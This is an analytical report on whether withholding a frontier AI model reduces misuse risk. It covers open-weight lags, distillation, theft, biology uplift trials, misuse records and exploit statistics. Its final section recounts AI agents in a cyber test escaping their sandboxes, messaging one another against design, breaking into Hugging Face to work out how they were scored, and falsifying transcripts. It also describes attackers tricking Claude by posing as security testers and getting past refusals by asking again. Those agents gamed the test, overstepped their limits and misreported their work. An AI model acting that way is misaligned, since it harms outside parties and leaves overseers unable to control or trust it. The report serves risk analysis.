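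Mythos Preview's lead also depended on the task. Epoch AI found that it was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning a known flaw into a working exploit, but Epoch AI was less sure how much it had improved the search for flaws. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a publicised flaw is easier than finding it first. Someone who only wanted to find flaws may therefore have had a substitute before Mythos Preview existed, but GPT-5.5 was not a substitute for someone who needed reliable exploits.

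AISI's tests were easier than a real attack. Testers told the model to attack, placed it inside the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The simulated company had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

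AISI's April and May posts do not state whether the developers' safeguards were on. For a joint test in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which describes the test, notes that the versions on sale keep those safeguards on. An ordinary subscriber therefore can't use all the ability that such a test measures. A security firm with approved access might get most of it, and so might a criminal who has found a reliable way past the filters.

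By late July, four publicly sold closed models had completed "The Last Ones", and the best of them succeeded six or seven times in ten. That matches the success rate of the partners' version of Mythos Preview on this one test, less than four months after Anthropic announced it. The Decoder doesn't name the four models, so one could be Anthropic's own Fable 5.

### Models with open weights

An open-weight model gives an attacker a more complete substitute for the withheld model, because its developer cannot restrict or withdraw it. It also arrives later, and estimates of the delay depend on how researchers decide that one model has caught up with another.

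Epoch AI estimates general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher estimated score, the lag would lengthen to six months. Someone who needs a model at least as good as the withheld one should expect the longer wait.

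Epoch AI gives two reasons why the gap may be even longer than this. The first is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks suggest, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting services that may degrade an open model's performance. Epoch AI's second reason is that the index leaves out models with few public scores and companies don't always release their best models, so the lag behind what companies use internally may be longer.

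For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used a simpler method in July 2026. AISI ran open and closed models on the same tasks, paired those that performed about equally, and compared their release dates. The main test was 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

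In the simulation "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has few such simulations and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, but AISI's headline figure of four to seven months doesn't include that result.

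| What researchers compared | When | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter standard |
| Cyber tasks (AISI, internal tests) | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Models released April and June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
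| "The Last Ones" (AISI) | The same models | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It may mean that the gap on cyber tasks stopped narrowing after the April leap by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, or only that Epoch AI and AISI measure different things. AISI had warned in July that its figure could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat that leap.

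AISI also warned against inferring the lag in other abilities from its cyber results. The four-to-seven-month lag therefore doesn't indicate when an open model might help a terrorist with a pathogen as much as a withheld one would. The lag varies even among harmless skills. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in a test of reasoning from photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Part of the lag is deliberate. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS in August 2025 partly because it was behind the frontier, and released the closed GPT-5 two days later. The larger GPT-OSS model scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Even o1, which OpenAI had released nearly eight months earlier, scores 142.8, so OpenAI could have published a stronger model. If a leading company abandoned this restraint, the lag could shrink in a day, and everyone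 counting on that time to prepare would have less of it than they expected.

### When a matching score is not a substitute

How soon others match a withheld model depends on what counts as a match. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. If one completion counts, an open-weight developer matched Mythos Preview's first success 100 days after Anthropic announced that model. But K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

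The gap was wider in exploit writing. The two institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. The leading American models scored 76.2%, K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The American models gained the ability to run any code, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 and GLM-5.2 did so on none.

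A success rate of one in ten might still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. AISI estimated that a full run of "The Last Ones" costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. V4-Pro refused only a few tasks, and AISI got past those refusals by asking again. In a real company's network, though, each failed attempt could alert the defenders, and the simulation doesn't include that risk.

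A group that has a model's weights may still be unable to use them. Commey distinguishes the date a model becomes available from the date a given group can use it. If an attacker needs a model, enough chips to run it and a skilled operator, the second date is when the attacker has all three. Commey also notes that a model might be an adequate substitute for the withheld one in finding flaws but a poor one in breaking into networks unaided.

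Conversely, a clearly inferior model may be all an attacker needs. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and each one pointed to the flaw it repaired, so the model did not have to find the flaws itself. *The Oracle's Gambit* includes this shortcut in its game. It is also a problem for defender-first windows, because when selected defenders use a withheld model to find and fix flaws in open-source software, the published fixes may give attackers enough hints to manage with a weaker model. Shipping each fix to users at the moment it becomes public would remove most of that problem.

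### Copying through a public service

Distillation depends on access to the model's answers, so withholding a model prevents everyone except its approved users from distilling it. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable by training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 does well on general benchmarks and poorly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a company distilling Fable would collect many answers about programming and few about attacks.

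If that is right, a company could sell access to a model while keeping its most dangerous skills from copiers. But K3's scores are weak evidence for it. A company that had trained less on hacking would get the same pattern, and GLM-5.2, which the accusation doesn't concern, did even worse on exploits. Any copying also probably affected only the late stages of K3's training, because Anthropic released Fable 5 just 37 days before K3 came out and soon suspended it for about 18 days. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. If both accusations are true, nobody can tell from K3's scores how much of its progress came from Fable's answers and how much from the chips.

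The measured lags already include the time saved by distillation, because developers of open models could query most of the best closed models within weeks of their completion during the period measured. Subtracting time for distillation from Epoch AI's four-month lag would therefore count it twice. If all the leading companies withheld their models, followers would lose this help and the lag would probably grow. It would probably grow much less if a single company withheld one model while its rivals kept selling theirs.

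### Theft

Others can get the withheld model itself, without its filters, only by stealing its weights. This can happen whether or not the model is released. A public service may need copies of the weights in more data centres, which gives thieves more places to try, but a model that a company's own staff use heavily also runs on servers that could be breached.

There is very little public evidence. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case by December 2025. The two closest incidents were of a different kind. Stability AI already planned to publish the Stable Diffusion weights that leaked, and the outsiders who reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a supplier would have been able to use the model but would not have had a copy of it.

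The lack of recorded thefts is only weak evidence that theft is rare. A careful thief leaves few traces, a company that notices a theft may prefer to stay silent, and an intelligence agency with a stolen model has strong reason to hide it. Theft could also matter far more than its average rate suggests. In the invented example above, a one-in-ten yearly rate hardly changed the attacker's average wait, but a state that has already got into the company's servers doesn't have to wait at all.

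### Whether release makes rivals hurry

A public release might also shorten the delay by prompting competitors to spend more and move faster. The forecasters OpenAI consulted before launching GPT-4 expected an effect of this kind but did not say how large it would be.

Release dates give rough evidence that, among companies with similarly capable models, one release changes little about what the others will have a few weeks later, although it may well affect when they launch. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. They score 155.9 and 155.3 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within its margin of error. Google followed two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 156.6. Since a training run alone takes weeks or months, none of these companies can have built its model in response to the others' launches that month. OpenAI must likewise have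 trained most or all of GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Long-term effects are harder to judge. All three companies may have been training hard in early 2026 because earlier products had shown how much money there was to make. Separating that effect from other causes would require the companies' budgets and training plans from before and after a major release, which outsiders don't have. ChatGPT is the product most likely to have changed rivals' plans, but it is a poor guide to the effect of one more release in a crowded market.

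The open-weight lag doesn't show whether followers depend on leaders' public releases either. It has stayed at roughly three to four months on Epoch AI's main measure since 2023, so followers have advanced about as fast as the leaders. That would happen whether they learned from each public release or improved independently, using better chips and published research available to everyone.

The frontier kept moving after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but this is weak evidence about whether withholding a model slows rivals, because news of what a model can do may itself spur them. Anthropic had published striking results and started a programme worth over $100 million, so its competitors had plenty of reason to hurry even though most of them couldn't use the model. A company that wants to avoid provoking its rivals would have to withhold the announcement too, which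 would require the secrecy that Kokotajlo objects to.

### The delay for different people

Withholding Mythos Preview probably delayed access to a comparable model by two weeks to four months, depending on which version one takes as the standard, for an organisation with approved access to a rival's model or a criminal group able to defeat that model's filters. If Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, the latest date it had planned, people who depend on open weights waited a little over three and a half months for a model that could finish the simulated attack once in ten tries. In July they still had no model close to the leading ones at writing exploits.

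People with only an ordinary computer may wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. This is the closest available figure for people with few resources, but it also compares only models. None of these studies measured how long an actual criminal gang, intelligence service or hospital took to start using an adequate replacement after a model was withheld. A hospital might need approval, a budget and new staff before it could use an open model that a gang had downloaded on the first day, yet the published lag would be the same for both.

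## Misuse: trials, expert forecasts and records

The time attackers need to replace a withheld model matters only if the model would have helped them. Researchers have tested this in a laboratory, asked specialists to predict it, and collected records of what criminals and spies have done with AI. The tests and forecasts mostly concern biology. Most of the records concern hacking, so there is the least direct evidence about biological misuse, which could kill the most people.

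### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with practical biology. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus not known to cause disease.

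The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the programs that normally screen for dangerous requests. The participants' access was therefore more like that of someone with stolen weights than that of an ordinary subscriber.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). On these figures the models didn't help, but with two more successes the model group would have had the higher success rate.

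Such small numbers can't exclude an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. They calculated that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with language models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

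After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues made a more sensitive estimate by pooling all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in a Bayesian statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The direct estimate for completing the whole core sequence was 1.32, with a similarly wide interval, rather than the near-tripling that compounding 1.42 over three tasks would suggest.

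There were clearer signs that the model helped with intermediate steps. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues monitored, a larger share of the model group reached the stage. Partial progress matters because a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. But the attacker would have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and combine the separate tasks into one project, and the participants did not have to do any of this.

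It is hard to predict how much a better model would change these results. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching than by reading, and a more knowledgeable chatbot would not change that. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the models often made mistakes about genetic sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer.

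Participants could use models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. When the results appeared in February 2026, the best public models were better than GPT-5, and stronger ones followed within months. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues 2025: *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and retrained the larger version of GPT-OSS to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Retraining cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly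 zero, with little loss of general ability.

They then compared the altered model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, altered GPT-OSS scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. In separate tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Altered GPT-OSS was weaker than o3 at hacking.

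OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model fell short of the "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near GPT-OSS's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a small amount of new biological capability, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

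In one respect, the comparison probably overstated what GPT-OSS added. OpenAI had retrained its own model for the tests but not its rivals' models, so an attacker could have got more out of those than their scores suggest. But OpenAI wanted to release the model and also ran most of the comparison. The scores also came from written tests. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on such tests, and the novices who used them in the laboratory gained little measurable benefit.

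The available substitutes changed while the work was under way. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because both came out after it had finished its analysis.

Wallace and colleagues also found reason to doubt a popular safeguard, filtering training data. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of GPT-OSS's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. But GPT-OSS did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in the same way, after both models were retrained to remove their refusals. Greenblatt hoped that filtering virology out of training data might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three. Removing all virology might still do that, but roughly halving several biology datasets had no obvious effect.

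This is the most direct evidence so far of what one model adds when others are available. But GPT-OSS was behind the frontier, so the test is weak evidence of what the best model at the time would have added.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

No experiment can measure how much AI raises the chance of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* instead reports the judgement of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, many of them with strong records in forecasting tournaments. According to TIME (2025), the survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose, in 2028. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

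| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but frontier models are proprietary and safeguarded and DNA companies must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The experts thus expected a capable AI to multiply the risk by four or five, and the safeguards to remove nearly all of the increase. The exact figures deserve little weight. An AI that helped half of all non-experts make influenza would be far more alarming than one that did well on a written test, but the median expert forecast a slightly lower risk from it.

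It is also impossible to tell from these figures how much of the fall to 0.4% comes from restricting access. If screening DNA orders alone would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.5%, restricting the models would contribute only another 0.1 percentage points. If screening alone would cut it only to 1%, restricting the models would contribute 0.6 points. The split depends on how many attackers would need to buy DNA from a company that screens its orders, and on how many could use AI to get round the screening.

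Even a separate figure for the AI measures would not show the value of withholding a model. The experts imagined a rule requiring frontier models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A company can meet both conditions and still sell access to everyone. The rule would also cover every frontier developer, whereas if one company withholds its model, its rivals' models stay on sale.

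Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but in April 2025 SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already had. By the experts' own forecasts, this should have raised their estimate of the risk fivefold, to 1.5%. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again.

A later survey of a different panel found no such rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The panel's median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although AI had by then passed the virology test. The two panels may simply have had different views. Alternatively, people who give a high number when they imagine an AI breakthrough may react less strongly once it has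 happened, or may come to think the test mattered less than they had supposed.

This second survey was mainly meant to test whether the panel could predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The median participant expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% for the model group, while the superforecasters predicted 16%. Panels like these have therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on virology tests and overestimated how much it would help a beginner with laboratory work.

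When 65 of the participants learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. That result would have moved the median estimate to 0.7%. So the panel expected a fivefold improvement in novices' success to roughly double the outbreak risk. That is plausible, since besides making a virus, an attacker must want to cause an epidemic, avoid arrest and release something that spreads. The panel did not expect such an improvement soon. Its median prediction was that 7% of the model group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

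A separate report from GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk step by step, using historical cases and expert opinion. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that a study of the operational side of an attack also finds significant results. According to the abstract on GovAI's website, the yearly chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from publishing the weights of dangerous models is ten times as high, but he was considering an occasional pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

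The laboratory trial cannot quite rule out the ten-point rise in this report, even for mid-2025 models. At the top of the trial's confidence interval, language models would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. But the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza, so a ten-point improvement on them would not mean an equal improvement on the harder task.

AI's contribution is difficult to quantify, and this may not change soon. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed out that biological data are uncertain, that results vary between settings and that much laboratory skill is hard to write down. Many were nonetheless confident that several layers of defence, including safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders, could reduce the risk now.

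### What developers catch

AI misuse leaves more traces in hacking than in biology. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

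*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the attackers persuaded Claude that they were a security company doing defensive tests, and that Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. The share of the damage that depended on Claude may be smaller, because a state-backed group can hire hackers or use another model, and it might have broken into the same organisations more slowly or at greater cost. Anthropic could not observe what the group would have done without Claude.

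The case for real uplift is stronger when the attacker has little skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding ability who sold ransomware made with AI. The company's later report of the same name (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop (2026), these include a workshop run by Chinese undergraduates that produced exploits, and a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

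That conclusion rests on selected cases. WDBO reported that Anthropic described them as its most notable and novel cases and said they "aren't typical misuse". Cases of a few students building exploits with AI show that it can be done, but they don't show how many people with similar skills tried and failed.

A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic (2026) banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them (about 560) had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

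The true number of misusers is almost certainly higher. Attackers who convincingly pose as security testers look like legitimate customers, and someone who spreads a project over several services may do nothing suspicious on any of them. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with other companies' models, and nobody can see what they do with open-weight models on their own computers.

A count of banned accounts can miss some misuse and still overstate the harm that a model adds. An account can be banned before its owner has hurt anyone, and some owners who did cause harm would have done so with other tools. The count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm that public access causes.

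A rise in reported misuse is hard to interpret because it could mean that more criminals are using a model, that the model has become more useful to them, or that the developer has improved its detection. A company that never investigates its customers will have no misuse to report, even if misuse is occurring.

Anthropic could discover the espionage campaign only because the attackers were using a model on its servers. If Anthropic had withheld the model, the attackers might have given up, or they might have moved to an open-weight model and continued unobserved. Suppose 100 criminals use a hosted model and its developer catches 20. The developer then withdraws the model, and 40 of the criminals give up while 60 switch to open-weight models. The developer's next report will contain no misuse, even though most of the criminals are still active and nobody is catching them.

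Withholding a model therefore gives up the chance to catch attackers, warn their targets and learn how they work, but it also denies attackers the model's help. This tradeoff is good if attackers have no alternative, but becomes worse if they can download a capable open model.

### Exploited software flaws

If public models were giving attackers a large advantage, one might expect more attacks on software. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counts 495 publicly catalogued software flaws for which evidence of exploitation by attackers first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, but the number of newly catalogued flaws grew by 45%. Exploited flaws fell as a proportion of new ones to 1.4%, from 1.9% a year earlier.

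VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also identifies 1,061 flaws found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, nearly the same as the rate for all flaws. Because there were only 14 cases, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Attackers had exploited only one of the 126 catalogued flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

These numbers are reassuring about one fear, that AI would fill the public catalogue with flaws that attackers then use in bulk. A VulnCheck researcher told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier models seem more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, 2026). Microsoft's patches are consistent with this. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July 2026 monthly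 update, three times the previous record of 206, set the month before.

But the 1.3% figure leaves out most of what AI might do for an attacker. People who report a flaw to the public catalogue usually want it repaired. An attacker who finds one with AI keeps it secret, and if somebody later discovers the attack, the catalogue may not record that AI was involved. The figure also excludes attackers' use of AI to exploit flaws that humans found. VulnCheck's data therefore reflect defenders' use of AI more than attackers' use of it.

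The data also end in June 2026, only a few weeks after the strongest models became public, and exploitation takes time to appear. Among flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days. Many flaws published in May or June had been public for less time than that when the data ended.

The same median was 120 days in 2025, which could mean that attackers are getting faster. AI may be part of the reason, since it can help turn a published fix into an exploit. But the surge in new flaws would also lower the median, even if attackers worked at the same speed as before, because more of the flaws they exploit would be recent.

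Another worrying figure is open to a similar doubt. *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026), by the security vendor Simulint, summarises Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that attackers got in through exploited flaws 31% of the time, up from 20% the year before. Simulint attributes the rise not to new abilities among attackers but to better protection of passwords and logins, which pushed them towards unpatched software. If so, the rise would have happened without AI.

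Counts of exploited flaws differ widely by source. For the six months in which VulnCheck found 495, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 239 and says the US government's list had 82. The companies that publish such counts also sell information about threats. A 10% change from one half-year to the next is small compared with these differences, so the effect of one model's release would be hard to see in any of the lists.

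### The difference that one model makes

| Evidence | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Several language models plus the internet, with the internet alone | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Test of GPT-OSS (Wallace and colleagues) | A retrained open model, with o3 and three open models that OpenAI did not retrain | Mostly below o3 or similar to it; slightly better than the open models on some tests |
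| Epidemic forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute) | A future in which AI reaches a given ability, with the experts' baseline | 1.5% and 0.3% a year |
| Banned accounts (Anthropic) | Nothing; it is a count of detected misuse | 832 accounts in a year |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | Flaws found with AI, with all catalogued flaws | 1.3% and 1.4% exploited |

This evidence bears on how much AI helps people do harm, but none of it measures the effect of one company withholding one model while others remain available. The two can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of would-be attackers succeed at some task with the internet alone, 9% with the best model already on the market and 10% with a new one. A trial comparing the new model with the internet would find that it multiplied the success rate by 2.5. Yet if the developer withheld it, attackers who used the existing model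 instead would still succeed 9% of the time. AI adds six percentage points to their success rate, and withholding the new model would remove only one, so *c* would be one-sixth.

Now suppose the rival model raises success only to 5%. The trial would give the same result, but withholding the new model would remove five of the six points. Withholding a model with a large measured uplift may therefore achieve a great deal or very little. Withholding a much stronger model could also be worthwhile even if the models of 2025 gave only a small uplift, because the stronger model might be the first to get beginners past a step where they had always failed.

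OpenAI's test of GPT-OSS is the only one of the five to compare a model with its substitutes, but it compared scores, not people's success at causing harm. A rival model's high score also matters less if that model refuses to help. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found huge differences in how readily models refuse dangerous biological requests, with the strongest protection in a handful of highly capable closed models. SecureBio warns that even this protection offers little practical security if highly capable open models are permissive. An attacker who cannot get around safeguards has to use the most capable model that will comply, which may be much weaker than the best one available. In that case, withholding a model that would have complied denies the attacker more than a comparison of the leading models suggests.

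## Harm and research by models inside the companies

In 2026, developers and governments reported cases in which AI agents got into other organisations' computers while developers were still training or testing the agents. No outsider took part, and some of the agents ran on models that have never been available to the public. Withholding a model from the public cannot prevent this kind of harm. The cases are therefore relevant to *s*, the share of risk that depends on release, although they are weaker evidence of its size than they first appear.

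### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a test, ExploitGym, to measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI switches off the filters it applies when customers use its models, so the result reflects the model's full ability. In July 2026, agents taking this test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords, keys, four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. They proposed a change to one of the repositories, but it never reached Hugging Face's users. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in someone's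 account on a service that OpenAI does not name.

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it. Agents running on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI sells played a smaller part.

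The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

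OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Some took part even though they noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assigned task.

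This is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but it has limits. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential material from their report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They left much of the reading of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

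Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 26 May, agents in training got onto the internet through a service that OpenAI provided for installing software, and around the same time an internal team noticed such behaviour. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Halting the tests from 27 June onward would probably have prevented the break-in two weeks later, whereas a decision about public release would have made no difference.

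Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing only on 19 July, when their activity in its own systems set off an alarm. By then they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

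### A health portal and a forgotten wiki

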